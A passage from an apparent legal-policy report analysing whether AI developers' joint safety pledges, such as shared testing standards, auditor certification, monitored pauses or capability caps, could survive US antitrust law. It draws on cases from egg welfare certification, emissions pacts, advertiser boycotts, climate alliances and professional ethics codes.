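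The 2004 statute may not help the developers much, because it protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them, although Symantec and ESET asked Freeman to extend it to participants. A body controlled by three or four developers would also struggle to show a balance of interests. MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025) reports that the Justice Department and the patent office told a court in a patent case that competition concerns are particularly acute where large implementers with market power control a standards body. Implementers are the companies that put a standard into practice, which in AI would be the developers.

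The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning would certify outside auditors. Certification alone resembles the petroleum institute's monogram, and each developer could decide for itself how much weight to give the certificate. The antitrust risk rises sharply if the three agree to exclude every uncertified auditor.

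## How enforced pledges fared in other industries

The lawsuits over conduit, gas burners and malware tests were mostly about which products a group would approve. A promise to pause AI development raises a different problem, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less to benefit people who are mostly not their customers. Egg farmers, vehicle makers, advertisers and asset managers have all made joint promises that they said were good for the public, and opponents attacked each one as an antitrust conspiracy.

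### Cage space and the 100% rule

In 2002 United Egg Producers, a trade group for American egg farmers, published guidelines for the treatment of hens. Farms had commonly given each caged hen about 48 square inches, roughly half a sheet of letter paper. The guidelines raised this in steps to at least 67, at which point an existing henhouse could hold about 28% fewer birds. They also banned replacing hens that died in their cages, a practice called backfilling.

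Farms that comply can label their eggs "UEP Certified". According to United Egg Producers' *About UEP Certified*, independent auditors check the farms every year, and more than 90% of American eggs now come from farms in the program.

The toughest enforcement device was the 100% rule, under which a producer could use the label only if all of its eggs met the guidelines. A company could not keep one roomy henhouse for a demanding supermarket and crowd the rest. One legitimate reason for such a rule is that shoppers might feel cheated by a welfare label from a company that mistreats most of its hens. But the rule also spread the reduction in hens across each member's whole business. A farm could leave the program without paying a fine, but it would lose the label, which mattered a lot if its largest customers insisted on certified eggs.

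Egg buyers began suing in September 2008. According to the Third Circuit's *In re Processed Egg Products Antitrust Litigation* (2020), they alleged that the program was one of three schemes to raise prices by making eggs scarcer. The trade group had also recommended that farmers slaughter hens earlier, hatch fewer chicks and make hens molt early, which stops them laying for a few weeks. A related group, United States Egg Marketers, exported eggs at below-market prices, which the buyers believed was meant to raise prices at home. Rose Acre Farms, a large producer, answered that animal-welfare scientists had developed the cage rules, that the short-term measures were only recommendations, and that the exports were a small surplus.

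### Two defense victories in Pennsylvania

Most of the cases went to a federal court in Philadelphia. In 2016 the trial judge, Gene Pratter, decided to evaluate the certification program under the rule of reason. Members had not expressly agreed to restrict supply, and each could own as many hens, build as many henhouses and sell as many eggs as it liked. The farmers also had evidence that hens with more space lay more eggs and that a ban on backfilling reduces disease.

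The first trial, in 2018, lasted five weeks. The jury found that Rose Acre had taken part in a single conspiracy to reduce the supply of eggs, and that the conspiracy covered all three schemes. But it also found that the conspiracy had not restrained supply unreasonably, so Rose Acre won.

The buyers argued on appeal that a proven conspiracy to reduce supply should be illegal per se, but the Third Circuit disagreed in June 2020. Earlier cases had applied the per se rule to competitors who cut output to raise prices, and the judges thought the buyers had failed to prove that purpose. The effect of the cage rules was also too uncertain for the per se rule, because the egg supply had grown during the period. The buyers said it would have grown faster without the program, but courts test that kind of claim under the rule of reason.

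Peter Carstensen, an emeritus law professor at the University of Wisconsin, criticizes this ruling in *The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs* (2023). He complains that the judges treated the rule of reason as the typical test for any agreement in restraint of trade, and so upheld a defense verdict from a jury that had found a conspiracy to limit the egg supply. The result is odd, but the buyers' own tactics partly explain it. They presented everything as one conspiracy and never asked Pratter to rule separately on the advice about early slaughter, which looked much more like an ordinary cartel's output cut than the cage rules did. The appeals court held that judges may choose a test for each part of an alleged conspiracy. Otherwise a plaintiff could add one obviously illegal act to a list of doubtful ones and get the per se rule for all of them.

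A group of grocery chains went to trial next, in late 2019. By then Rose Acre was the only egg producer left in the case because nine others had settled, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Pratter told the jurors that the three alleged restraints "must all be part of a single conspiracy", as the Third Circuit quoted her on appeal. The jury found no such conspiracy. The grocers objected to the instruction, but the appeals court held in March 2021 that it matched the case they had chosen to try (United Egg Producers, 2021).

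### The food manufacturers' victory in Illinois

Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé buy processed egg products in bulk for their factories. They pursued their own case in federal court in Chicago, against Rose Acre, the two trade groups and Cal-Maine Foods, the country's largest egg producer. The trial began in October 2023.

The defendants said they had adopted the welfare rules to please customers. Cal-Maine's chairman testified that Walmart and other big grocery chains had insisted on the rules to protect their brands, and Rose Acre's chief executive gave a similar explanation, according to Law360's *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. et al v. United Egg Producers, Inc*. If that was true, each company had a good reason to join regardless of what its rivals did, like the film distributors who each preferred downtown cinemas. The food companies' lawyers replied that the evidence of price fixing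 was sometimes "blatant".

On 21 November 2023 the jury found all four defendants liable to the food companies that had sued them. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023) records that Judge Steven Seeger applied the rule of reason to every alleged restraint, including the ones that looked most like a cartel. Defendants usually prefer that test because it is harder for plaintiffs to meet.

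The jury found that the conspiracy had injured the food companies from October 2004 to December 2008 but rejected their claim for 2009 to 2012, according to Just Food. The companies asked for $25.3 million and the jury awarded $17.7 million, which trebling raised to more than $53 million. Cal-Maine Foods puts the final judgment of November 2024 at $43.6 million. The difference is probably Kellogg's share, because Cal-Maine had settled with Kellogg in 2019. Each remaining defendant is liable for the full amount, so a company that played a small part can end up paying all of it if the others cannot pay.

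The parties disagree about what the jury thought of the welfare program. Jenner & Block, the food companies' law firm, says the jury found a conspiracy with four parts: the short-term measures, the exports, the limits on hens per cage and the ban on backfilling. The last two came from the certification program. But Cal-Maine Foods said after the trial that the jury had found that the program itself "does not constitute a restraint of trade". Both accounts may be accurate. The jurors could have objected to the two rules that reduced the number of hens without condemning the audits, the label or the program as a whole. That would favor certification in general, but not certification that requires companies to produce less.

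In September 2024, Seeger refused to overturn the verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Egg Producers, Trade Groups Denied Judgment in Conspiracy Case* (2024) reports that he found enough evidence that the food companies had suffered an antitrust injury. The defendants filed new motions that December and posted a bond so they would not have to pay while the case continued. In July 2026, the food companies were still asking for an update on those motions, according to MLex's *Cal-Maine says US DOJ settlement doesn't justify lifting stay* (2026). No appeals court had yet reviewed the verdict.

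In the settlement in that headline, reached in June 2026, Cal-Maine and two other producers resolved Justice Department claims that they had manipulated the price quotations buyers and sellers use as a benchmark. Cal-Maine denied wrongdoing. Neither the complaint nor the settlement was about the treatment of hens.

### Why the same program won and lost

All three juries applied the rule of reason, so the legal test does not explain the difference, but they answered different questions. In Pennsylvania, the buyers had committed to arguing that all three schemes formed a single conspiracy. The 2018 jury had to decide whether the schemes together were unreasonable, and it may have excused some because others were respectable. In 2019, jurors who thought the exports were unrelated to the cages had to find for the defendants. The Illinois jury seems to have had more freedom to decide which practices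 belonged to the conspiracy.

The juries also took different views of the effect on supply. Seeger told his jurors to ask whether a conspiracy had "caused the supply to be lower than it otherwise would have been", so it mattered little that American farms were producing more eggs than before. This is a question for economists, and juries that hear different experts can reasonably disagree. The Illinois jurors evidently took it seriously, since they accepted the claim for some years and rejected it for others.

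Neither the Pennsylvania rulings nor the Illinois verdict settles whether welfare certification is legal. One company may use a program as a quality label while another uses a program with the same text to manage supply, and much depends on what else the members were doing at the time. If AI developers agreed on a safety test and also discussed how to slow their releases because computing power was expensive, a plaintiff would present the test as part of the slowdown. The developers would be better off keeping the two subjects apart, or not discussing a slowdown at all.

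### Voluntary programs that limit output

After losing in Illinois, the defendants argued that the program could not have restrained trade, because it was voluntary and the trade group could not enforce its recommendations. They also argued that the companies the jury had found to be conspirators were too small to affect the market. Cal-Maine put their combined share at 15.5%, and Rose Acre relied on a figure of 20.4%.

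In January 2024 the Department of Justice asked to file a brief against both arguments. On market share, it argued that a jury may count every farm that restricted supply because of the program, even farms that had not joined the conspiracy. On that reasoning, a court could hold a small group of leading AI developers responsible for a standard's effect on the many companies that copy them.

The department's argument about voluntary programs is more important. It pointed out that any trade-association program is voluntary if a firm can leave the association. Firms also join price-fixing cartels voluntarily, because cooperation is more profitable than competition. The department also relied on *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, where advisory codes had damaged competitors without binding anyone.

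This seems hard to reconcile with Judge Easterbrook's view that there is no restraint without an enforcement mechanism. The department distinguished his case on the ground that the ophthalmologists' academy had only given an opinion and had not organized competing surgeons to perform fewer operations. The egg producers' group, as the food companies described it, organized competing farmers to keep fewer hens. On this reasoning, penalties matter most when a standard does not limit output. If the standard itself limits output, a court can find a restraint even without a penalty for ignoring it.

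Seeger upheld the verdict eight months later, but that does not mean he adopted the department's reasoning. If other courts adopt it, AI developers who jointly promise to release fewer models could not avoid antitrust liability simply by leaving out the fines.

### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on a framework for reducing their cars' emissions. The Trump administration was preparing to weaken the federal standards, and the four companies promised to cut emissions further than the weaker rules would require, on every car they sold in the United States. Ordway and Brody explain in *How Companies Can Conspire To Save The Planet* that the framework was voluntary at first, although California promised to turn it into regulation if the new federal rules were insufficient.

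The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation on the theory that four competitors might have agreed among themselves to stop competing over fuel economy and price. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board called the deal in effect an agreement to raise the price of gasoline cars and steer customers towards electric ones. On this view, Ford could make more electric cars on its own if customers wanted them, and would need an agreement with Honda only to protect itself from competition.

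A carmaker that spends money on cleaner engines may lose sales to one that does not, and most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the car. A carmaker may also prefer one predictable standard to years of litigation between California and Washington. Both reasons explain why Ford would want its competitors to make the same promise, and that is part of what made the Justice Department suspicious.

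Critics suspected a political motive because President Trump had attacked the deal on Twitter in August 2019. John Elias, a career lawyer in the Antitrust Division, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2020 that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after those tweets. Makan Delrahim, the division's head, denied that politics had played a part. He had defended the investigation in *USA Today*, writing that "no goal, well-intentioned or otherwise, is an excuse for collusion". That principle is sound, but it does not explain why the division chose this deal or why it acted when it did.

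The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case. That August the four companies and Volvo each signed a separate, binding contract with California. The contracts made the promises easier to enforce and gave the carmakers a better answer to a claim that they had bargained with one another.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

Makers of heavy trucks made a firmer promise in July 2023. In the Clean Truck Partnership, they and their trade association agreed with California's air regulator to follow the state's emissions rules, which required manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks. They promised to comply even if a court or the federal government struck the rules down. In return, California relaxed some requirements and promised at least four years' notice before new ones took effect.

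That promise to comply in any event was both the enforcement mechanism and the main antitrust problem. Without the regulation that protected the companies, only the agreement limits how many diesel trucks each may sell. The problem became real in June 2025, when Congress revoked federal permission for the truck rules.

The FTC investigated the partnership as a possible agreement among competitors to restrict output. In August 2025 it closed the investigation after the four largest heavy-truck makers (Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo) and the trade association disavowed the agreement and promised not to make another like it. The companies had little reason to resist, because they had just sued California to escape the same agreement. Their promises are poor evidence that the FTC would have won in court.

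California saw the federal campaign as an attack on its climate policy. The FTC answered that state regulators cannot authorize competitors to restrict output by private contract. That October California sued the four manufacturers for breach of contract, and in a separate case about federal power over emissions, a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the partnership. No court decided whether the partnership violated antitrust law.

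AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose they contract with California to keep independent monitors in their labs and to halt training when a monitor objects, and they agree to stay bound even if Congress overrides the state's AI laws. That commitment would protect the safety measure against a change of government. But if Congress did override those laws, the contract would limit the developers' output without a valid regulation behind it.

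### Advertisers and X

The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, in 2019. Companies did not want their advertisements to appear beside terrorist videos or hate speech, and GARM gave them and the social media platforms common definitions of such content. GARM had no power to fine advertisers or make them leave a platform.

Twitter lost many of its advertisers after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In August 2024 the company, by then renamed X, sued the federation and several large companies. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) lists Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive among the defendants. X alleged that they had used GARM to organize a boycott that cost it billions of dollars. In effect, X described the shared standard as nominally voluntary but enforced by the loss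 of advertising.

GARM halted its work two days after X sued, before a judge had considered any arguments. Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that GARM stopped because it could not afford to fight the case.

Judge Jane Boyle permanently dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026. She held that X had not shown antitrust injury, the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. Losing customers is not enough, even if they leave together. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) notes that X's claim failed even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices. The judge considered whether the alleged boycott was meant to help competing platforms, but X had not shown that the boycott had let them corner the market, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed*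 (2026).

The decision would help hospitals or banks that jointly refused to buy an AI model because it had failed a safety test. They are the developer's customers and gain nothing from its decline. It would help much less if OpenAI and Google had organized the refusal, because they would gain the business the developer lost. That was roughly the situation in *Fashion Originators' Guild*, where the boycotters competed with the makers of the copied dresses. Boyle also did not decide whether the advertisers had made an agreement, or whether brand safety would have justified one.

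The federation won in court but still gave up the standard. In July 2026 it settled with X and agreed not to revive GARM or start a similar initiative, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). In a separate ruling, a federal judge dismissed a similar lawsuit by the video platform Rumble for several reasons, including that Rumble had sued in the wrong place. The dismissal was without prejudice, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*, so Rumble could sue again.

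### The FTC's Omnicom order

In 2025 the FTC pursued the boycott theory when it reviewed the advertising company Omnicom's plan to buy its competitor Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. Both companies buy advertising space for clients, and the FTC argued that with one fewer large agency, the rest could coordinate more easily. It allowed the deal under a consent order, a settlement that the FTC can enforce.

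The order forbids Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Clients may still tell Omnicom where they do not want their own advertisements to run. The order therefore separates individual choices from collective ones, much as Section 1 does. But Omnicom accepted the order to complete a merger, and no court ruled on whether advertising agencies had organized an illegal boycott.

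Critics saw the order as an attempt to protect conservative publishers and punish people who had criticized X. The FTC answered that collusion among advertising agencies can distort competition and public debate, and that the order leaves each advertiser free to choose where to advertise. The critics had better evidence in a related dispute, in which the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

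An AI standard could attract similar attention if it covered what models say about politics. Developers that agreed to withhold their models from apps that spread election falsehoods could expect a federal agency to ask who had decided what was false. A shared rule against helping people make nerve gas would be less likely to draw an agency's attention.

### Asset managers and coal

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. All three owned shares in the same competing coal companies. The states alleged that the managers used their votes and their influence over management to make those companies produce less coal, raising both its price and the companies' profits. The states cited the managers' membership of climate alliances as evidence of a common plan. These included the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative,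 whose members promised to support net-zero emissions by 2050, and Climate Action 100+, through which investors pressed large polluters to cut emissions.

This alleged conspiracy is less direct than the egg farmers', because asset managers do not mine coal. BlackRock called the theory absurd and warned that the lawsuit would discourage investment in the coal companies the states wanted to help. Investors who own shares in several competitors can profit when all of them produce less, as a cartel does, though it would otherwise be odd for investors to damage a company whose shares they own. The harder question is whether the three managers caused the cuts, since cheap natural gas had been displacing coal for years.

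The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states in a joint statement of interest in May 2025. The agencies argued that reducing carbon emissions was no more a defense here than it would be for airlines that fixed prices and flew less as a result. In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims go forward, including the federal antitrust claims. The ruling means only that the theory is plausible enough to litigate. Vanguard settled in early 2026 without admitting wrongdoing.

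BlackRock's defenders regard the lawsuit as part of a Republican campaign against climate-conscious investing. All eleven states had Republican attorneys general, and the agencies that backed them were part of the Trump administration. The agencies replied that the law is the same whatever the companies' goal. The egg case gives them some support, because Biden appointees at the Justice Department took an equally strict view of a voluntary program that reduced output. Politics may influence which pledges the government challenges, but the legal theory is not unique to one party.

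### The net-zero alliances

Several climate alliances loosened their requirements or closed before any court ruled on them. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, required its members to set and publish targets for the emissions of the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican attorneys general warned members in a letter that the alliance might violate antitrust law, and many more insurers left. The alliance made its targets optional that July and closed in April 2024.

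The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted a little longer. Nineteen state attorneys general demanded documents from its American members in 2022, and the six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with a limit of 1.5°C of global warming, and the alliance closed that October. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities within days. It later prepared to return with a looser commitment that no longer mentioned 2050.

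Antitrust law was only one of the pressures on these groups. Texas and other states had also threatened to withdraw public business from firms they accused of boycotting fossil fuels, and some banks may have welcomed an excuse to drop an expensive promise. Still, the alliances chose to loosen the terms that gave members real obligations, as one would expect from Felstead's argument about AI pauses. For a few months, the insurers who made their targets optional had a safer agreement, but it required almost nothing of them.

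The table lists what happened to each pledge by December 2026. A dash means that nothing of that kind is known.

| Pledge | Enforcement device | Court rulings | Settlements and investigations | Withdrawals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg welfare certification | Audits; loss of the label unless the whole flock complied | Farmers won in Pennsylvania in 2018 and 2019, upheld on appeal; buyers won in Illinois in 2023, with motions still pending in July 2026 | Many producers settled with buyers | – |
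| Carmakers' 2019 framework | None at first; later, separate contracts with California | – | Justice Department closed its inquiry in 2020 without a case | – |
| Clean Truck Partnership | Contract to follow California's rules even if they were struck down | No antitrust ruling; a judge temporarily barred California from enforcing it | FTC closed its inquiry in 2025 after the companies' promises | Four truck makers disavowed it in 2025 |
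| GARM's advertising standards | Loss of advertising, according to X | X's suit dismissed permanently in 2026; Rumble's dismissed without prejudice | Federation settled with X in 2026 and agreed not to revive GARM | GARM closed in 2024, two days after X sued |
| Advertising agencies' alleged boycotts | Joint steering of clients' spending, according to the FTC | – | Omnicom accepted a merger order in 2025 | – |
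| Asset managers' climate pledges | Shareholder votes and pressure on coal companies, according to the states | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2025 | Federal agencies backed the states; Vanguard settled in 2026 | BlackRock left the net-zero initiative in 2025, which then suspended its work |
| Insurers' and banks' net-zero alliances | Required targets; loss of membership | – | State attorneys general sent warnings and demanded documents | Both loosened their rules, then closed in 2024 and 2025 |

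## Whether safety can justify an enforced restraint

The federal agencies argued in the coal case that lower carbon emissions were no defense. They were applying a principle that the Supreme Court set out most fully in a 1978 dispute over engineers' fees. The principle matters to AI developers because the natural defense of an enforced safety standard is the same one the engineers made, that unrestrained competition will get people hurt.

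### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics barred them from competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing a fee. If they couldn't agree on a fee, the client could move on to another engineer, but could not compare two offers side by side. An engineer whose client insisted on comparing prices had to withdraw from the job.

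The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society answered that good design takes expensive testing and calculation, so engineers who had to underbid one another would do worse work and endanger the public. It also said it had never enforced its ban, but the trial judge found that the Society and its members policed the ban by contacting engineers and prospective clients.

The trial judge ruled against the Society without deciding whether low bids had ever led to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the question did not need to be decided. Justice Stevens called the appeal to public safety "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument for a restraint. Courts applying it consider only whether the restraint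 promotes or suppresses competition. The Society's defense confirmed the harm to competition, since the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up.

In his view, Congress had assumed that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among sellers on both. He accepted that the assumption might sometimes be wrong but held that judges may not reconsider it. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act.

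The ruling did not restrict individual decisions. A client could ignore low bids, and an engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the project. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by the Society's traditional method. But Stevens wrote that one buyer's decision to do without price competition does not entitle sellers to impose it on every other buyer. By the same logic, a hospital may buy only tested models, but four developers cannot use that hospital's preference to justify denying untested models to every other customer.

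### Good causes that did not count

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to medical care. Dental insurers had begun to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for X-rays to check claims. The Federation, which had fewer than 100 members, forbade them to send any. One of its founders had earlier told colleagues that they were fighting "an economic war". The Federation argued that nobody can diagnose a patient properly from X-rays alone, so insurers would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

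The Court rejected the defense as a matter of law because the defense assumed that customers with more information would make worse choices. It also rejected the defense on the facts, because the FTC had found no evidence that the insurers' reviews harmed patients, and only a licensed dentist could recommend that an insurer refuse a claim. The Court added that even if the X-rays were useless, the insurers were entitled to find that out for themselves. AI developers who agreed to hide their models' failure rates, arguing that customers would misread them, could expect courts to reject that defense too.

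The lawyers' boycott in Washington was a more sympathetic case. In September 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. Within ten days, officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city soon raised the rate to $35 an hour. An administrative judge at the FTC wanted to dismiss the case because the boycott had done no harm. The commission disagreed, and in 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se.

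The Court assumed in the lawyers' favor that the old rates were unreasonably low, that better pay had produced better representation, and that the city would not have acted without the boycott, but it still ruled against them. For AI developers, this is probably the most discouraging of the precedents, because a court could assume an agreement had prevented a disaster and still condemn it. But the lawyers had agreed to withhold their work to raise its price, and a contract to run safety tests has no such aim. The ruling is a much greater threat to an agreement that a court regards as a plain limit on output.

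In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA asked the U.S. Supreme Court for lenient treatment because its members exist to educate students rather than to make money. The Court unanimously refused. Justice Gorsuch wrote that it had regularly turned down defendants who claimed to serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition" (reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog).

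The courts were willing to consider one of the NCAA's arguments because it concerned what customers want. The NCAA said that fans value college sports partly because the players are not professionals, so limits on pay preserve a distinct product. The trial judge accepted enough of this argument to leave the limits on athletic scholarships in place, but struck down limits on education-related benefits such as scholarships for graduate school.

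### Improving competition and fearing it

Under these cases, a defendant may justify a rule by showing that it makes competition work better, for example by giving buyers information they lack, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Most arguments about safety agreements depend on this distinction.

Agreeing on a common disclosure format is well within what antitrust law permits. Suppose the four developers agree to measure and report in the same way how often their models leak confidential data. A hospital can then easily compare the models, and a developer with a safer model can win business by proving it. The agreement would be much harder to defend if it also forbade developers to publish anything beyond the agreed figures, because that would deprive customers of information, as the Indiana dentists' agreement did.

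A minimum test before release is a closer case. Its defenders can say that a common minimum lets a hospital buy an AI model without fear of a hidden defect, and that it might expand the market by attracting customers who would not otherwise trust one. But if the hospital can read the test results, a plaintiff will ask why the hospital should not be free to buy a model that failed. A research laboratory, for example, might sensibly accept a model that leaks data if it works with public data. The agreement is easiest to defend when it requires developers only to pass a test for flaws that customers cannot see and would almost never accept.

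Under antitrust law, safety does not justify an agreement to cap capability. Suppose the developers promise not to release any model above a certain score on a test of scientific reasoning. Customers can generally tell that a more capable model is more useful, and many want one. The developers would be defending the cap on the ground that the race to build such models is dangerous, which is the engineers' argument applied to a different product. A cap that applied only to models with a specific hidden defect would be easier to defend, but it would be close to a minimum safety test.

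A lawyer can describe many safety rules either way. The developers might argue that one company's disaster would frighten customers away from every company's models, so a shared minimum standard protects demand for the whole industry. This resembles the NCAA's argument about fans, and it may well be true. But the Court warned in *Alston* that a party cannot escape scrutiny by relabeling a restraint as a feature of the product. The developers would need evidence, such as surveys or lost contracts, that customers hold back from buying for this reason.

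### More room for the professions

The opposing line of cases starts with a footnote in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). The Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers but added in the footnote that the "public service aspect" of a profession might justify treating some of its practices differently from those of an ordinary business. The engineers relied heavily on this footnote. Stevens replied that ethical rules can satisfy the rule of reason when they regulate and promote competition. He said a rule against deceptive bids might do so, but a ban on all competitive bidding went too far.

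Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the engineers should lose but thought Stevens had gone too far in ruling out benefits other than increased competition. Blackmun would have left open whether such benefits could ever justify a restraint. A medical association that sets minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors, and he doubted that such a rule should have to increase competition to be lawful. The engineers' ban was too broad in any case, because it applied even when a client had given every engineer complete information about the project.

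The professions had more success in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). About three-quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, whose code banned false or misleading advertising. Dentists who broke the code and refused to comply faced censure, suspension or expulsion. The FTC found that the association had in practice stopped dentists from advertising low fees or across-the-board discounts, and from making any claim about quality in their ads, including one dentist's promise of "gentle dentistry in a caring environment".

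The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the lower court had condemned these restrictions too quickly. Justice Souter wrote that dentists know far more than their patients, who may be unable to tell whether a filling failed because of poor work or because they bit something hard. Restrictions on claims that patients can't verify might therefore improve competition. Justice Breyer dissented, writing that the association had made almost no effort to separate true claims from false ones, and that a dentist advertising a discount might need two pages of the telephone book to make every disclosure the association required. The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for the association in 2000.

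*California Dental Association v. FTC* is the most useful precedent for AI developers, since their customers probably understand AI models even less than dental patients understand dentistry. It would support a rule barring members from advertising a model as safe unless they publish the tests behind the claim. But the Court was deciding how closely to examine restrictions on advertising, and the dentists had not agreed to treat fewer patients. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* stresses that the majority did not require a full market study in every such case. A court could still condemn a cap on model releases fairly quickly.

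A 1993 Third Circuit decision, *United States v. Brown University*, comes closest to accepting a social benefit as a justification. MIT and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to coordinate their awards so that a student admitted to several of them would pay about the same at each. The Justice Department called this price fixing. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost. The appeals court ordered the trial judge to reconsider, because the agreement might have let more poor students attend and improved everyone's education by making the student body more diverse.

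The judges presented these social benefits as benefits to the universities' customers, since poor students gained a choice they had not had and all students got a better product. They also gave weight to the universities' charitable status and the lack of evidence that they were trying to raise revenue. AI companies could make a similar argument about benefits to customers, but they could not rely on those other two factors. The decision also carries less weight since *Alston*, where the Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar appeal to the special character of higher education. No court decided whether MIT's agreement was lawful, because the Justice Department settled with MIT that December. Congress then gave universities a limited exemption for need-based aid, which lapsed in 2022.

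### The doctors and the chiropractors

In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a court went furthest in letting a profession defend a boycott by citing concern for the people it serves. The AMA's code said that doctors should not associate professionally with anyone who practiced without a scientific basis, and the AMA applied this to chiropractors. Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors sued in 1976, alleging that the AMA was trying to eliminate their profession, but a jury sided with the AMA.

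In 1983 the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial. It declined to apply the per se rule because a medical ethics rule about scientific method raised questions of some "delicacy and novelty". It also described what became known as the patient-care defense, under which the AMA could win even if its boycott had restricted competition. The AMA had to prove that it was genuinely concerned about scientific method in patient care, that the concern was objectively reasonable, that it was the main motive for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive would have dealt with it adequately.

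Judge Susan Getzendanner rejected the AMA's defense in 1987, after the second trial. She ruled that the AMA had not shown that its concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a milder approach, such as a public education campaign, would have been inadequate. She ordered the AMA to stop the boycott, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed in 1990. AI developers who tried a similar defense would have to prove all four points about a risk that experts dispute. Outside the Seventh Circuit, they would also have to persuade the court to adopt the defense.

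### A code of ethics for AI engineers

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2021) uses these cases to propose that AI engineers might lawfully promise one another not to build unsafe AI. O'Keefe draws three conditions from the cases. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or the level of output, and it must try to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work.

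O'Keefe claims only that the engineers would have a plausible argument for avoiding the per se rule, not that such an agreement would be legal or would even survive the rule of reason. In O'Keefe's view, their best hope is to compare the promise with uncontroversial medical rules against unscientific treatment.

Engineers already have some rules of this kind. The ethics board of the Society that lost in 1978 has advised that an engineer may not remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, and that a computer engineer may not write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knows of no antitrust challenge to engineering ethics rules other than the 1978 case, and infers that similar rules for AI would be fairly safe from one. The evidence is weak, because hardly anyone loses much business when an engineer refuses to remove an exit light, while a promise not to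 build the industry's most profitable product would give many more people a reason to sue.

Each condition is also harder to meet in AI than it first appears. Engineering is a learned profession, but most people who build AI models have no engineering license, and the organization that writes the American licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because so few people took it. O'Keefe suggests that engineers arguably have no financial interest in the promise, which would make it look less anticompetitive. But many AI engineers own shares in their employers, which might gain value if competitors slowed down.

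O'Keefe argues that the promise restricts output only by keeping a defective product off the market. Developers do not profit from a higher price on a product they refuse to make at all. This argument is persuasive for a model that leaks patient records, but less so for a general refusal to build more capable models, because developers would then keep selling their existing models without competition from better ones.

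AI companies would have even more trouble than engineers with the first condition. Their association would be a trade association, and calling it a professional society would not help if the companies controlled its decisions. The Indiana dentists similarly called their federation a union, but they eventually gave up that argument. If the companies agreed to hire only people who followed the code, they would also undermine the engineers' claim to be acting as a profession.

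The companies may not need the comparison with professional ethics to defend ordinary testing standards, since courts already tend to judge those under the rule of reason. They would need it most to defend an agreement not to build certain models, but that is where the comparison is weakest.

### Harm to people who buy nothing

Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns harm to people who are not customers. A buyer may be satisfied with a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Better information for buyers would not prevent that harm, and might make it worse by showing criminals which model to choose. O'Keefe accepts that this kind of harm cannot be the market failure that justifies a restraint, because under *California Dental* the restraint's benefits have to reach consumers.

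Felstead thinks that frontier AI may be "different in kind" because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A court might therefore view a monitored pause more favorably if it begins only after a failed test. But harm to outsiders was already part of the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Society had expressly pleaded danger to the public. AI developers could add that the danger is greater in scale.

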